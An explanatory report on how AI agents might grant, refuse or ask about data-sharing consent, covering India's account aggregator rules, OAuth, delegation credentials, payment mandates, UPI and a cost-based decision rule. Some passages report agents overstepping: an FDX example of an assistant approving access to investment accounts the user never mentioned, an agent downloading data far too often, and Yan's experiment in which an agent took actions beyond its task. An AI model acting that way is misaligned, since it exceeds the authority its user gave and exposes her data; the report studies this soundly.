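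An agent that tried to approve the request itself would face several obstacles. Sahamati's *ReBIT's AA Client Standards* (2026) describes security requirements that ReBIT published in April 2026 for aggregators and the institutions that receive data. They include two-factor authentication, binding the mobile app to one SIM card and phone, and recognising a customer's browser by its technical characteristics. The app must also disable remote access and ask customers to authenticate again after a period of inactivity. An agent that operates a browser on its provider's servers would probably fail these tests, because it would not be using the borrower's phone or browser.

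An agent on a customer's own phone might pass the security tests. The customer would have bound the phone to the app herself, and if the agent could read her text messages, it could also read one-time codes. The tests establish that the approval came from the right device, but that is now weaker evidence that the right person gave it. The app must also work with screen readers for blind customers, which may make the agent's job easier, because the labels that identify the "Approve" button to a screen reader can also identify it to an agent.

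The remaining obstacle is ReBIT's rule that consent management must happen directly between the customer and the aggregator. This could exclude any agent that makes the decision, or it could allow the agent as the customer's tool, so that she is still dealing with the aggregator directly, as in the American appeals court's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity. ReBIT wrote the rule to keep lenders out of the consent process, and the rule does not mention AI agents. Until someone settles the question, a developer should assume the stricter reading, since the RBI's requirement of explicit consent also supports it.

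Aggregators themselves could offer to answer requests for their customers, but the directions only weakly support this. They give aggregators the function of "obtaining, submitting and managing" consent, and a company might argue that an automatic reply is a form of management. But an aggregator has to obtain consent from the customer, and it can hardly do that by supplying the consent itself. The directions also forbid aggregators to use outside service providers for the business of account aggregation. That would make it difficult to hand the approval step to an AI company, although an aggregator could presumably still buy software and run it itself.

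An AI company cannot receive bank data directly through the network unless a financial regulator has registered it. It may supply technology to a registered lender. It might also obtain the data from the customer, because aggregators are allowed to let customers download their own financial information. ReBIT requires the app to decrypt this data only on the customer's device and to mask, password-protect and watermark the files. If the customer then gives a file to her agent, the limits that the consent artefact places on the lender do not bind the agent's developer.

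Withdrawing consent is easier for an agent than giving it. Sahamati's code lets a customer begin a withdrawal through the lender or the bank, which should direct her to the aggregator to finish it. Under a proposal still being discussed when the code appeared, the aggregator would treat consent as withdrawn as soon as the lender reported it, without asking the customer to confirm. If the bank reported it, the customer would have to confirm, in case the bank had made a mistake. If this were adopted, an agent could end a lender's access by writing to the lender on the customer's behalf. The code rules out irrevocable consent but leaves the consequences of withdrawal to the lender and the customer. Before withdrawing consent, the borrower's agent should therefore find out whether her interest rate would go back up to 11 per cent.

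If the RBI did let agents approve some requests, it could use its power under the directions to prescribe further contents for the artefact. It could require each artefact to state whether the customer approved the request herself, an agent applied her rule, or an agent predicted her choice, and to include a reference to any rule applied. An auditor could then tell the three borrowers apart, and a lender could decide not to rely on a prediction.

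### Approvals that customers do not understand

In December 2025 Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, told an event in Mumbai that most customers authorise data sharing without reading the details. "Nobody understands the fine print. And they give a single consent for everything," he said, according to the news agency PTI. Tewari said that institutions used that consent across products such as loans, wealth management and new accounts. He urged the industry to build better safeguards itself and warned that regulators might otherwise impose a ban.

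Two days later, Sahamati welcomed the remarks in its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025) and promised to discuss them with members in order to introduce "additional guardrails". The statement described the network as built on customer control and informed consent, but offered no evidence that customers understood what they approved and did not address the claim about a single consent.

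PTI's report gives no figures to support Tewari's claim, so the claim is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. It is still credible, partly because State Bank is an active member of the network and had little to gain from making it look bad. The claim also fits the study of phone permissions by Groschupp and colleagues, in which participants often granted access that brought them no apparent benefit.

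The claim about a single consent is harder to reconcile with the rules, since every artefact must state a purpose and the recipient may not use the data for any other. If Tewari is right, some institutions either describe the purpose so broadly that it covers almost anything, or ignore it. An auditor could tell which by comparing the purposes stated in a sample of artefacts with the products the institution used the data for.

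ReBIT's April 2026 standards require apps to give the "Approve" and "Reject" buttons equal size and visibility, avoid preselected options, and let customers answer separately when an institution seeks several consents. These rules make refusing easier and remove some of the designs that mislead AI agents as well as people. They cannot ensure that anyone reads the terms, and separate answers will not help if a single request has a very broad purpose.

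Tewari's criticism weakens a user's past consents as evidence for an agent that predicts her choices. A customer who approved a broad request without reading it has shown that she wanted a loan, and perhaps that she wanted to finish the form, but not that she accepts monthly monitoring. Collecting more consent artefacts would not solve this, because a model trained on unread approvals learns only to predict more unread approvals. The most common answer among other customers would be a poor guide for the same reason.

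Some consents are still good evidence. If the borrower rejected a request and approved a narrower one, or chose two of her five accounts, she probably paid attention. ReBIT now requires aggregators to send customers a monthly message about their active consents and the data that institutions have collected, so a customer who leaves a consent in place has at least had repeated chances to reconsider. Because many people will ignore those messages, an agent should treat withdrawing a consent as stronger evidence than leaving it in place.

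The new standards also offer a way to test Tewari's claim. Aggregators had to change their consent screens, and they probably did not all do so on the same day. Researchers could compare how often customers approved the same kind of request before and after each change. If approvals fell sharply once both buttons were equally visible, the screen's design must have caused many of the earlier approvals. If approvals hardly changed, customers may have been happy to share their data, or they may still not be reading the requests. To find out which, researchers would have to ask some customers what they thought they had agreed to.

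### Fees and interoperability

Until recently, a lender had to make a separate arrangement with each aggregator and often worked with only a few. A borrower whose bank had no connection to the lender's aggregator could not complete her application. In October 2026 the RBI's governor announced that aggregators would become interoperable, so that a customer of one could share information held anywhere on the network. The original deadline was the end of December, but Business Standard reported that ReBIT had brought it forward to 1 December. The chief executive of one technology company expected some larger banks to need more time.

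Interoperability should make a customer's consents easier to review. With one aggregator, she or her agent could apply a rule such as "no lender may have continuing access" to all her financial consents. Relying on one aggregator would also make a mistake there more serious, because an agent that gained control of her account could approve requests for everything she had linked to it.

A common pricing model began on the same day. The institution that receives the data pays a fee, which the bank, the aggregator and Sahamati share. According to Sahamati, the fee applies to each successful transfer for each account. Customers pay nothing directly. Charging for each transfer gives lenders a reason to ask for data less often, which is good for privacy. But an aggregator earns its share of the fee only if its customer approves a request and the lender collects her data.

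That matters little while the customer decides for herself on a neutral screen, but an aggregator that supplied an agent to decide for her would have the same conflict of interest as a developer that takes a fee from the lender. Because the fees continue with every monthly update, the aggregator would gain most from approving the long, frequent consents that expose the most data.

### Consent managers

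India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 creates a second kind of intermediary, the consent manager. This is a registered company through which people can give, review and withdraw consent, both within and outside finance. India Briefing's *India DPDP Act Phase 2* (2026) reported on 14 November that the registration portal had opened, so there is no evidence yet of how consent managers behave.

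The Act makes a consent manager accountable to the person and requires it to act on her behalf. The government's November 2025 rules add that it must act in a fiduciary capacity towards her, which means putting her interests ahead of its own, and avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that handle her data. The RBI's directions impose no such general duty on aggregators, though they require a charter that guarantees customers' rights. Sahamati's code refers to an aggregator's "fiduciary duty towards the citizen", but in a guideline that was still under discussion.

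A fiduciary duty would forbid a consent manager from letting the lender's payments motivate it to approve the lender's request. Like any duty of loyalty, it would not settle which standard the manager should follow. It also would not establish that the manager may choose at all. The Act describes people giving consent "through" a consent manager, which suggests that the manager transmits a decision the person has already made. The authority of an AI agent inside a consent manager would therefore be clearest when it passed on the person's answer or withdrew a consent at her request.

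The two systems overlap, because an aggregator already does for financial data much of what a consent manager will do for data in general. Sahamati describes an aggregator as the customer's "consent manager". LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) compares them to two guards with different qualifications who watch separate entrances to the same vault. The RBI's directions apply in addition to other laws, so an aggregator cannot treat its licence as an exemption from the data protection Act. If an aggregator also had to meet the consent manager's duty to avoid conflicts of interest, it would need to explain how it can do so while earning a fee on each transfer.

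The practical difficulty for users is that their consents may be recorded in two places. A borrower might share bank transactions with a lender through an aggregator, and employment records with the same lender through a consent manager. Either record alone would understate how much the lender had learned. An agent with permission to read both could combine them for her without having the power to consent.

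### Sahamati's draft framework for AI agents

The network's own proposal for AI agents is still a draft. Sahamati Labs, the organisation's innovation arm, has published a design paper for discussion, *A Framework For AI Agents in Account Aggregator Ecosystem*. According to the announcement, the paper proposes a way to govern agents that act on consumers' financial data. The announcement also invites views on how to make these agents secure, transparent and aligned with consumer consent. A presentation by Gopinath and Kolga, of Sahamati Labs and Google Cloud, lists a governance framework for agents "operating on consent" among the organisation's projects.

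An agent that operates on consent could use data its user has already agreed to share, as a budgeting assistant might, or it could agree to share data on the user's behalf. The consent artefact suits the first kind of agent well because it states which data the agent may use and until when. For the second kind, the framework would also have to specify who may approve a request, by what standard, and what record of the reasons the agent must keep. Sahamati has a financial stake in the answer because it now receives part of the fee for each data transfer.

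## How other systems carry a user's authority

An account aggregator's consent artefact records what data may be shared and with whom, but not whether the customer approved the sharing herself, her agent applied a rule she had set, or her agent guessed what she wanted. Engineers have designed other ways to convey a user's authority to a company that deals only with her software, and these differ mainly in how much the company can verify about what she wants.

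### Access tokens

OAuth is a widely used protocol that lets a person give one service access to data held by another without sharing her password. If the borrower's lender used OAuth instead of an aggregator, it would send her to her bank's website, where she would log in and see a list of the access the lender wanted, such as reading her transactions. Each item on the list is called a scope. If she approved, the bank would issue the lender a token, a string of characters that the lender would present whenever it wanted data. The bank would check each time that the token was genuine, had not expired and covered the request. If the token covered only her transactions, the bank would refuse a request for her investment accounts.

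The bank can verify that someone logged in as the borrower and approved these scopes for this lender, but not that the borrower did so herself. If her agent had her password and clicked "approve", the lender would get the same token. OAuth's designers also wanted access to continue while the user is away, so the lender could collect its monthly updates for four years without any further sign of what she wants.

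### Delegation credentials

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth so that a company can tell when it is dealing with an agent and who sent it. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token that identifies her. She registers her agent with the same provider, and the agent gets its own token, which can describe its abilities and known limitations. She then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, when its authority expires and where a company can check whether she has revoked it.

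When the agent books a hotel, it presents these tokens, and the hotel verifies them to confirm who sent the agent and what that person allowed it to do. South and colleagues argue that this reduces the need for the legal doctrine of apparent authority, because the hotel no longer has to judge the agent's authority by appearances. The user also benefits, because if her token excludes consent to marketing, the hotel can hardly claim it thought the agent had her permission to tick the "selected partners" box.

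A company that verifies an agent's permission to answer for a user has not verified that the user would give the same answer. If a token lets the agent decide about data sharing with travel companies, a hotel can confirm that the agent may tick the consent box, but not that the user would have ticked it. To check the agent's prediction, the hotel would need the evidence behind it, such as the user's past choices and remarks about privacy, which would reveal more about the user than the box asks for.

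How well the tokens work also depends on the limits written in them. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce on its own, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software then enforces. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the folders for "projectAlpha" but not in any financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks "financials2023" by name.

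This would help with the borrower's instruction to "keep my spending private". The model would have to decide whether the rule blocks lenders or only public display, and she could correct its interpretation before any lender asked. She might still miss a mistake in a long list of rules, and rules she approved can become outdated. South and colleagues leave to future work how reliably models translate such instructions.

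They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as folders and accounts, because software can list resources more easily than it can define tasks. That works well for a rule about which bank accounts the agent may access, but less well for consent, which depends on the purpose as well as the data. The borrower might show bank statements to a landlord but refuse to show them to an advertiser.

The scheme has a privacy drawback because the identity provider can see which services the agent visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a user or agent can present without always going through a single provider. The holder can also reveal only the part of a credential that a company needs.

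### Open questions in North American finance

Most sharing of bank data with apps in North America relies on token-based standards from the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry group. Its April 2026 brief, *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards*, examines how agents strain those standards. Some agents work inside an app company that already holds a token, and they choose which data to fetch. Others log in with the customer's password and read the screen, so the bank may not be able to tell them apart from the customer. Agents can also manage consents on the customer's behalf, which is the use that bears most directly on her authority.

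FDX gives the example of a customer who connects her bank account to a budgeting app and asks her assistant to keep it connected. The assistant renews the app's access whenever it expires, without asking her. When the app requests access to her investment accounts for a new tax feature, the assistant approves that too, because it infers that the feature suits her financial goals.

The customer chose the first connection herself. The assistant followed her instruction when it renewed the connection, though she may not have expected that instruction to last for years. She never mentioned the investment accounts, so the assistant relied on a prediction of what she would choose or a judgment about her interests. The bank would see the same completed consent screen in each case.

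FDX asks how long delegated authority should last, whether an agent may widen access on its own, and what counts as "meaningful consent" when software completes the consent screen. It also asks how much a bank should know about an agent. Full identification would cover the application, its operator, the underlying model, and the customer who delegated the task.

The brief mentions digitally signed consent, verifiable credentials, time limits on delegation and extra authentication for risky actions, but only as ideas under discussion. It invited comments until 29 May. It does not address who is liable for an agent's mistakes. Extra authentication would help most in the budgeting example, provided the request went to the customer and not her assistant. The assistant could keep renewing the access she chose, but she would have to authenticate before it could add the investment accounts.

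But stricter tokens could backfire. A customer might use the same agent for budgeting today and comparing mortgages tomorrow, and each task needs different data. FDX warns that if its standards cannot accommodate these changing needs, agents may return to logging in with passwords. The bank would then lose even the limited evidence that a token provides.

Requests can also be within scope and still be excessive. In another of FDX's examples, an agent with permission to read a checking account downloads the full transaction history every five minutes instead of checking for updates once a day. Each download is valid, so a bank would have to look at the pattern of requests to detect the problem.

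Revoking a token stops an app from receiving new data but doesn't delete the data it already has. By then, the app's agent may have stored six months of transactions in its memory as summaries and spending patterns, which are harder to find and erase than a database record. FDX's technical standards have historically left retention and deletion to contracts and regulation.

### Signed instructions to buy

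A purchase has a definite product and price, so a merchant can verify more about a customer's wishes than a bank can when it shares her data. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, uses signed records called mandates to link each payment to something the user approved.

If the user is present, her agent assembles a shopping cart and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to supplying those goods. The agent then shows her the final cart on a trusted screen, which the participants rely on to obtain her informed approval. She authenticates herself and signs a Checkout Mandate listing exactly what she is buying. The merchant keeps the mandate as evidence in case of a dispute, and a separate Payment Mandate can go to the card network and her bank. Any of the companies involved can still require her to confirm the payment.

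If she will be away, the agent first tells her how it has interpreted her request, and she confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check. The mandate she signs lists conditions instead of a finished cart. In one of AP2's examples, the agent is told to buy a certain pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The mandate stays "open" while the agent looks for a match and "closes" when it finds one. A merchant unsure whether it can meet the conditions can require her to come back and confirm.

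An open mandate is an advance instruction that a merchant can check. Anyone can compare a price of $95 with a limit of $100. In another of AP2's examples, the user wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The merchant can check the price, but the agent has to judge what the user would count as close. In effect, the agent uses substituted judgment to fill the gap in her instruction.

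Mandates could work for some data requests. The borrower might sign one that lets a lender see a year of her statements once, if the lender offers her an interest rate below 10 per cent. Unlike a consent artefact, this mandate would record what she was promised in return, so an auditor could check that she got it.

*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility for agents' payments and that the missing piece is practical proof that an agent had authority. That is plausible for payments, but when an agent consents to data collection, even a perfect record of its authority would not prove that the user was informed.

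### Spending limits in India

India has gone further than most countries towards letting software pay from a person's bank account. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the country's instant payment network, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). A feature called UPI Circle lets an account holder allow someone else to pay from her account, and in October 2025 NPCI extended it to devices and software. The account holder's protection is mainly a cap on how much the software can spend. *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025), by lawyers at Khaitan & Co, describes the extension as a foundation for payments by AI agents.

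The account holder links the software through her UPI app, using two-factor authentication, while the two devices are close together. The software can then pay merchants in India up to 5,000 rupees (about $53) at a time and 15,000 rupees a month. In the first 24 hours, it can spend no more than 5,000 rupees in total. Before each payment, her bank checks the identifiers of the user and the device. She can link up to five devices or pieces of software, so if all five went wrong at once, she could lose 75,000 rupees (about $790) in a month.

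The account holder can unlink the software in the app, and the software's authority lapses after six months without use. Dubey notes in *UPI on Internet of Things* that the account holder remains liable, and expects disputes about whether a payment reflected what she intended. The bank's checks would not settle such a dispute because they cover only the software's identity and the amount, not whether she wanted the goods.

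NPCI has also been developing a protocol for AI agents that would let them make small payments without approval each time. According to Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, the plan combined UPI Circle with Reserve Pay, which sets aside money in the customer's account for several later payments. Banks currently limit these reserves to about $105 for up to 90 days, though NPCI might change the limit for agents. Customers would set rules for when an agent may pay and how much, and the system would keep an audit trail. NPCI also planned a liability framework but had not disclosed its details.

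The protocol has no launch terms because NPCI postponed the launch. NPCI had planned to unveil it at a Mumbai conference on 10 September 2026, but told the industry late the night before that it would not. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that the central bank had not yet cleared the protocol, and that NPCI expected to spend the next few months on concerns such as user protection and liability when agents "go rogue".

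In June, the payments company Pine Labs launched a private alternative called P3P, which lets an agent make UPI payments after the customer has authorised it once. According to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026), the first service to use it was Gullak, whose customers can have an agent buy gold when the price reaches a target, a condition that is easy to check.

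### Why data has no spending limit

Whichever standard an agent follows, a spending limit caps the user's loss if the agent misreads an instruction, predicts her choice badly or misjudges her interests. The same protection would be very useful for data, but money has two properties that data lacks.

Two wrong payments of 2,000 rupees cost the user 4,000 rupees, whoever receives them, but the harm from disclosing data depends on who receives it and what else they know. A hotel can do little harm with the user's home address, but a violent former partner could use it to find her. Her pharmacy payments and her calendar might each reveal little, but together reveal an illness.

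A refund can also restore lost money, whereas nobody can undo a disclosure, even if the lender later deletes the borrower's statements.

An agent could instead limit how many companies receive data, how many months of statements they see, or how long their access lasts. These limits reduce exposure, but the amount shared is a poor measure of harm. Sharing a single passport number could do more harm than sharing thousands of entries from a year of listening history, which the user may not mind.

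In differential privacy, statisticians add random noise to each published result and use a "privacy budget" to track how much the results could reveal about any one person. This works for statistics about large groups, but it would not help a traveller, because an airline needs an exact passport number.

A more practical approach is to share less. A bank could issue the borrower a signed statement that her income exceeds a certain amount, and she could show the lender that statement instead of her transactions. A mistaken grant would still be irreversible, but the lender would not learn about her church or her doctors.

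### Terms that the user proposes

In most of these systems, a company states what data it wants and the user or her agent answers. Under IEEE 7012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, the user instead proposes the privacy terms and the website accepts or declines them, which is why supporters call the standard MyTerms.

The user chooses from a short list of ready-made agreements published by a neutral non-profit organisation, as a photographer might choose a Creative Commons licence. One agreement might let a website use her data only to provide the service she asked for. When she visits a site, her browser or agent offers the agreement in a form the site's software can read. If the site accepts, both sides keep matching records of the agreement.

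MyTerms suits advance instructions better than the other designs. The user decides beforehand how websites in general may treat her data, and her agent passes that decision on without interpreting or predicting anything. Because the wording is standard, the website can verify exactly which terms she chose. She can use her own copy of the record to hold the site to them.

Under MyTerms, the user makes a separate agreement with each site, so each record can name the company, which general browser settings often don't do. The simplest case is an agreement that only restricts what a site may do. If an agreement allowed tracking or advertising, the site would still have to meet the other conditions for valid consent.

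The main weakness is that a site can refuse the user's terms. Do Not Track failed to stop tracking partly because advertisers could ignore it, and a website that earns money from personal data has little reason to accept terms that forbid this. If the site refuses, the agent must either leave or consider the site's own terms, and it needs some other standard to decide whether to accept them. A short list of agreements also cannot cover every rule a user might want, such as the borrower's rule that lenders may see a year of statements once. A record of what a site promised also does not show whether the site kept its promise.

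### The designs compared

None of these designs lets a third party check whether an agent predicted its user's choice correctly or served her interests. The table uses UPI's existing rules for software because NPCI has not launched its agent protocol.

| Design | Standard it can express | What a third party can check afterwards | How withdrawal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | Instructions about which data a company may reach | Whether access stayed within the approved scopes and dates | The user revokes the token, which stops new data but deletes nothing |
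| Delegation credential | Instructions, including permission for the agent to use its own judgment | Who authorised which agent, and within what limits | The user revokes the credential or lets it expire; the agent's earlier consents need separate withdrawal |
| AP2 mandate | The user's own choice if she is present; instructions with conditions if she is away | Whether the purchase matched the signed cart or the measurable conditions | A refund can reverse a completed purchase |
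| UPI delegation to software | None; it caps the loss under any standard | Which software paid, which merchant it paid and how much | The user unlinks the software, or its authority lapses after six months without use |
| MyTerms | Instructions, as standard privacy terms | Which terms the user offered and the site accepted | Depends on the agreement and the law; data already shared may remain with the site |

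## Setting the rule for granting, refusing and asking

An agent's designer has to decide in advance which requests the agent will grant, which it will refuse and which it will put to the user. The systems compared above only carry or record the resulting answers. One workable procedure is to sort the requests, pick the answer with the lowest expected loss, check a sample of the results with users, and correct the mistakes.

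### Sorting the requests

The harm from a wrong answer depends mainly on four features of the request. Sensitivity is how much damage the data could do in the wrong hands. Reversibility is whether the user can undo the effects. She can often stop further sharing, but she can seldom undo the effects of data already shared. The recipient may be a named company that needs the data or a group of unnamed partners. Duration can range from a single transfer to years of access. The table sorts requests from the Lisbon trip, the car loan and an ordinary news site.

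| Request | Sensitivity | Reversible? | Recipient | Duration | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics cookies on a news site | Low | Mostly | The site and its supplier | Months | Apply the decision rule |
| Airline's advertising trackers | Moderate | Partly | Many advertisers | Months | Refuse, under her rule |
| Passport number for the flight | High | No | The airline, which needs it | One trip | Grant, under her rule |
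| Hotel's "selected partners" | Moderate | No | Unnamed companies | Open-ended | Refuse unless she has said otherwise |
| Health information for a wheelchair | High | No | The airline, which needs it | One trip | Always ask |
| Bank transactions for the car loan | High | No | The lender | Four years | Always ask |

The list of requests that always go to the user should be short, because each entry takes attention she needs for the others. Good candidates are health data, continuing access to financial accounts, identity documents when none of her rules covers the recipient, information about her children or friends, and terms that commit her to pay. Account passwords probably belong on a second list, of things the agent never hands over. Many people would add more to that second list. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7 per cent would never give an agent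 access to sensitive data, and 58.9 per cent would never give it access to email or other personal information.

Designers can also look for the kinds of data people disagree about, since predictions are least reliable there. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants disagreed most about account credentials and employment details, where the standard deviation of their answers was 0.498 (an even split between yes and no gives 0.5). For music listening history it was 0.125, meaning that nearly everyone agreed. Designers still have to consider how much harm a wrong guess would do, because people can largely agree about sensitive data too. Medical test results were among the ten kinds of data that participants agreed on most.

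*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run from April to July 2026, of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37, personal finance 2.07, physical health 1.95 and mental health 1.51. Across all areas, 15 per cent of answers were "the entire amount" and 16 per cent were "none". Both answers were more common in finance, at 17.0 and 18.7 per cent respectively, so a single default for financial requests would suit few people.

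The survey asked about tasks, and a task that people gladly delegate can contain requests they would want to answer themselves. People were most willing to delegate travel, but booking a trip may involve disclosing a passport number and a disability. Worry about privacy did not predict how much people would delegate once the researchers had accounted for trust in the AI and other factors. Finance tied with mental health for the most privacy concern, but people were fairly willing to delegate it. A designer therefore cannot treat willingness to hand over budgeting as permission to share bank data. One of the five finance tasks was combining information from several accounts, but too few people rated each task to give separate results.

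Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person makes the important decisions. One participant wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto, though 66.2 per cent asked for some kind of help or collaboration. People who wanted no AI at all did not get the question.

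### Choosing the cheapest answer

For requests that no instruction settles and that are not on the always-ask list, the agent can compare the expected costs of its three options. Let p be the probability that the user would agree, G the cost to her of a wrong grant, R the cost of a wrong refusal, and k the cost of asking her. If the agent grants, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it refuses, it is wrong with probability p. The average costs are therefore:

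granting = (1 − p) × G

refusing = p × R

asking = k

The agent takes whichever is smallest. The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured these costs for real users.

| Case | p | G | R | k | Granting | Refusing | Asking | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive request | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | Ask |
| Minor request | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | Grant |
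| Sensitive request, tired user | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 5 | Refuse |

The prediction is the same in all three rows, so accuracy alone cannot determine what the agent should do. Granting has a lower expected loss than asking only when p is greater than 1 − k/G, which is 0.98 for the sensitive request and 0.6 for the minor one. When Wu and colleagues' predictor granted a request, it was right 92.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, the expected loss from granting would be 7.2 for the sensitive request and 0.36 for the minor one, against 2 for asking. Of these two requests, the predictor would be accurate enough to grant only the minor one.

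The procedure uses all three standards. Instructions are hard limits applied before the calculation. If the user has ruled out continuing access for lenders, the agent refuses without working out p, however large the discount. Substituted judgment supplies p. The best interests standard sets G and R, which measure how badly each mistake would hurt her. Both should reflect what she cares about, so a borrower who values privacy on principle has a higher G than one who only worries about fraud.

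The value of p has to be calibrated, so that the user would agree to about nine in ten of the requests to which the agent assigns 0.9. Designers cannot assume that a model's own confidence is calibrated. Groschupp and colleagues compared two models' confidence with the share of people who made the same choice. The two measures were moderately correlated for GPT-4o, at 0.51, but uncorrelated for GPT-4.1, whose confidence averaged 97 per cent. A developer should therefore compare predictions with users' real answers and correct the scale before using it in the rule.

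It is hard to put a number on the harm of a wrong disclosure, but only the ratios between G, R and k affect the answer. A user could instead say how many unnecessary questions she would accept to prevent one wrong grant. If she says 50, then G is fifty times k, as in the sensitive example. Most users will never answer such a question and will keep the defaults. The provider is the obvious party to set those defaults, but this is risky if it earns money when users share data. Lowering G from 100 to 5 turns "ask" into "grant" without any change in the prediction, and nobody could detect this from a log that recorded only p. A regulator or standards body could set a minimum G for each class of request. The user could then raise or lower the value for herself, while the provider could only raise it.

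In the car loan example, the evidence about the user conflicts, so suppose p is 0.5. Refusing wrongly would cost her at most $460, so refusing costs her about $230 on average. That far outweighs the trouble of one message, so the agent asks her. If the offer is about to expire and she hasn't answered, then at even odds the agent should refuse if a wrong grant would be worse for her than losing $460. It probably would be, because the grant would share a year of past bank transactions and four more years of monthly updates.

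The user's answer may also give the agent a rule for later requests. The agent should consider how many later questions this will save when it decides whether to ask, so it may ask about a minor request that it would otherwise have decided alone.

### What a question costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that share one person's attention, assigns separate penalties to interrupting her, the time she takes to answer, and the delay to the task. Delay matters little for the lender's offer, which stays open for three days, but a cookie banner that blocks the page holds up everything else. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties for questions that take effort to answer or have little justification, and limits how many times the agent can interrupt. The limit has the same effect as a rising k, since the agent has to save its remaining questions for requests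 where a mistake would do more harm.

Fatigue also raises k because people who answer many questions pay less attention to each. The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

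Fatigue would explain the decline, but the starting point is more worrying. Five in six testers approved the dangerous command before they had much reason to be tired, so many were probably not reading the prompts at all. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may well read a question about their own bank account more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, a third of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default.

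The simple rule assumes that asking always produces the right answer. Suppose instead that the user approves a share e of the requests that she would refuse if she read them properly. Asking then costs:

k + (1 − p) × e × G

For the sensitive request, the loss from asking is 2 + 10e, which exceeds the 4.5 loss from refusing once e passes 0.25. So if she approves more than a quarter of the requests she would want to refuse, the agent serves her better by refusing than by asking. If she were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the loss from asking would be about 10.6, slightly more than from granting the request without asking her.

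An experiment suggests that people also overestimate how much protection "ask" gives them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions outside the task, they approved two thirds of them. Of the 23 people who had chosen "ask" for private data, 15 let the agent read their bank transactions, which the task did not require.

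This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who had set no rules and reviewed each action. The experiment doesn't show why, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. But a "never" rule would have blocked every private-data action without stopping anything the task needed, and only ten of the 35 chose it. Yan suggests the settings screen should show users how many questions an "ask" rule is likely to lead to. Once someone has approved the same recipient several times, the agent could also propose a rule for that recipient alone.

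How the agent asks matters too. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval and 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Users often reject a plan because they want a better one, and plans differ from prompts in many other ways. Even so, one message before the Lisbon trip listing everything the airline and hotel are likely to want would probably get a more considered answer than six pop-ups during the booking. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that 81 per cent of its 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at chosen points along the way to confirming it only at the end. Timing matters even more for consent, because by the end the data has already been sent.

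### Auditing the agent's answers

The rule works well only if its estimates are accurate, so an auditor independent of the provider should regularly check the agent's decisions with the users they affected. The auditor draws separate random samples of the requests the agent granted and refused, then shows each user the request as it originally appeared and asks for a fresh answer. Users don't see the agent's answer or reasons, because many participants in Groschupp and colleagues' study changed their minds after reading the model's.

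Wrong grants and wrong refusals need separate rates for each level of sensitivity. Otherwise, a few dozen wrong answers about medical records will barely affect a rate that includes thousands of correct ones about cookies. The auditor also has to state what each rate is a share of. Wu and colleagues' predictor wrongly granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that users would have refused, but those same mistakes made up only 7.2 per cent of everything it granted. Sampling an agent's grants produces the second kind of figure, and a provider could make its agent look twice as safe by comparing that with a competitor's figure of the first kind.

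The rates also need a correction for chance, such as kappa, because an agent that grants every request will make few wrong grants where users nearly always consent.

Small samples are nearly useless for checking how often an agent's grants are wrong. Suppose a provider promises that at most 5 per cent are wrong, and the auditor worries that the true figure is 10 per cent. In a sample of 20 grants, a 10 per cent rate would produce two wrong grants on average. But an agent with a 5 per cent rate would produce two or more about 26 per cent of the time, and an agent with a 10 per cent rate would produce none about 12 per cent of the time.

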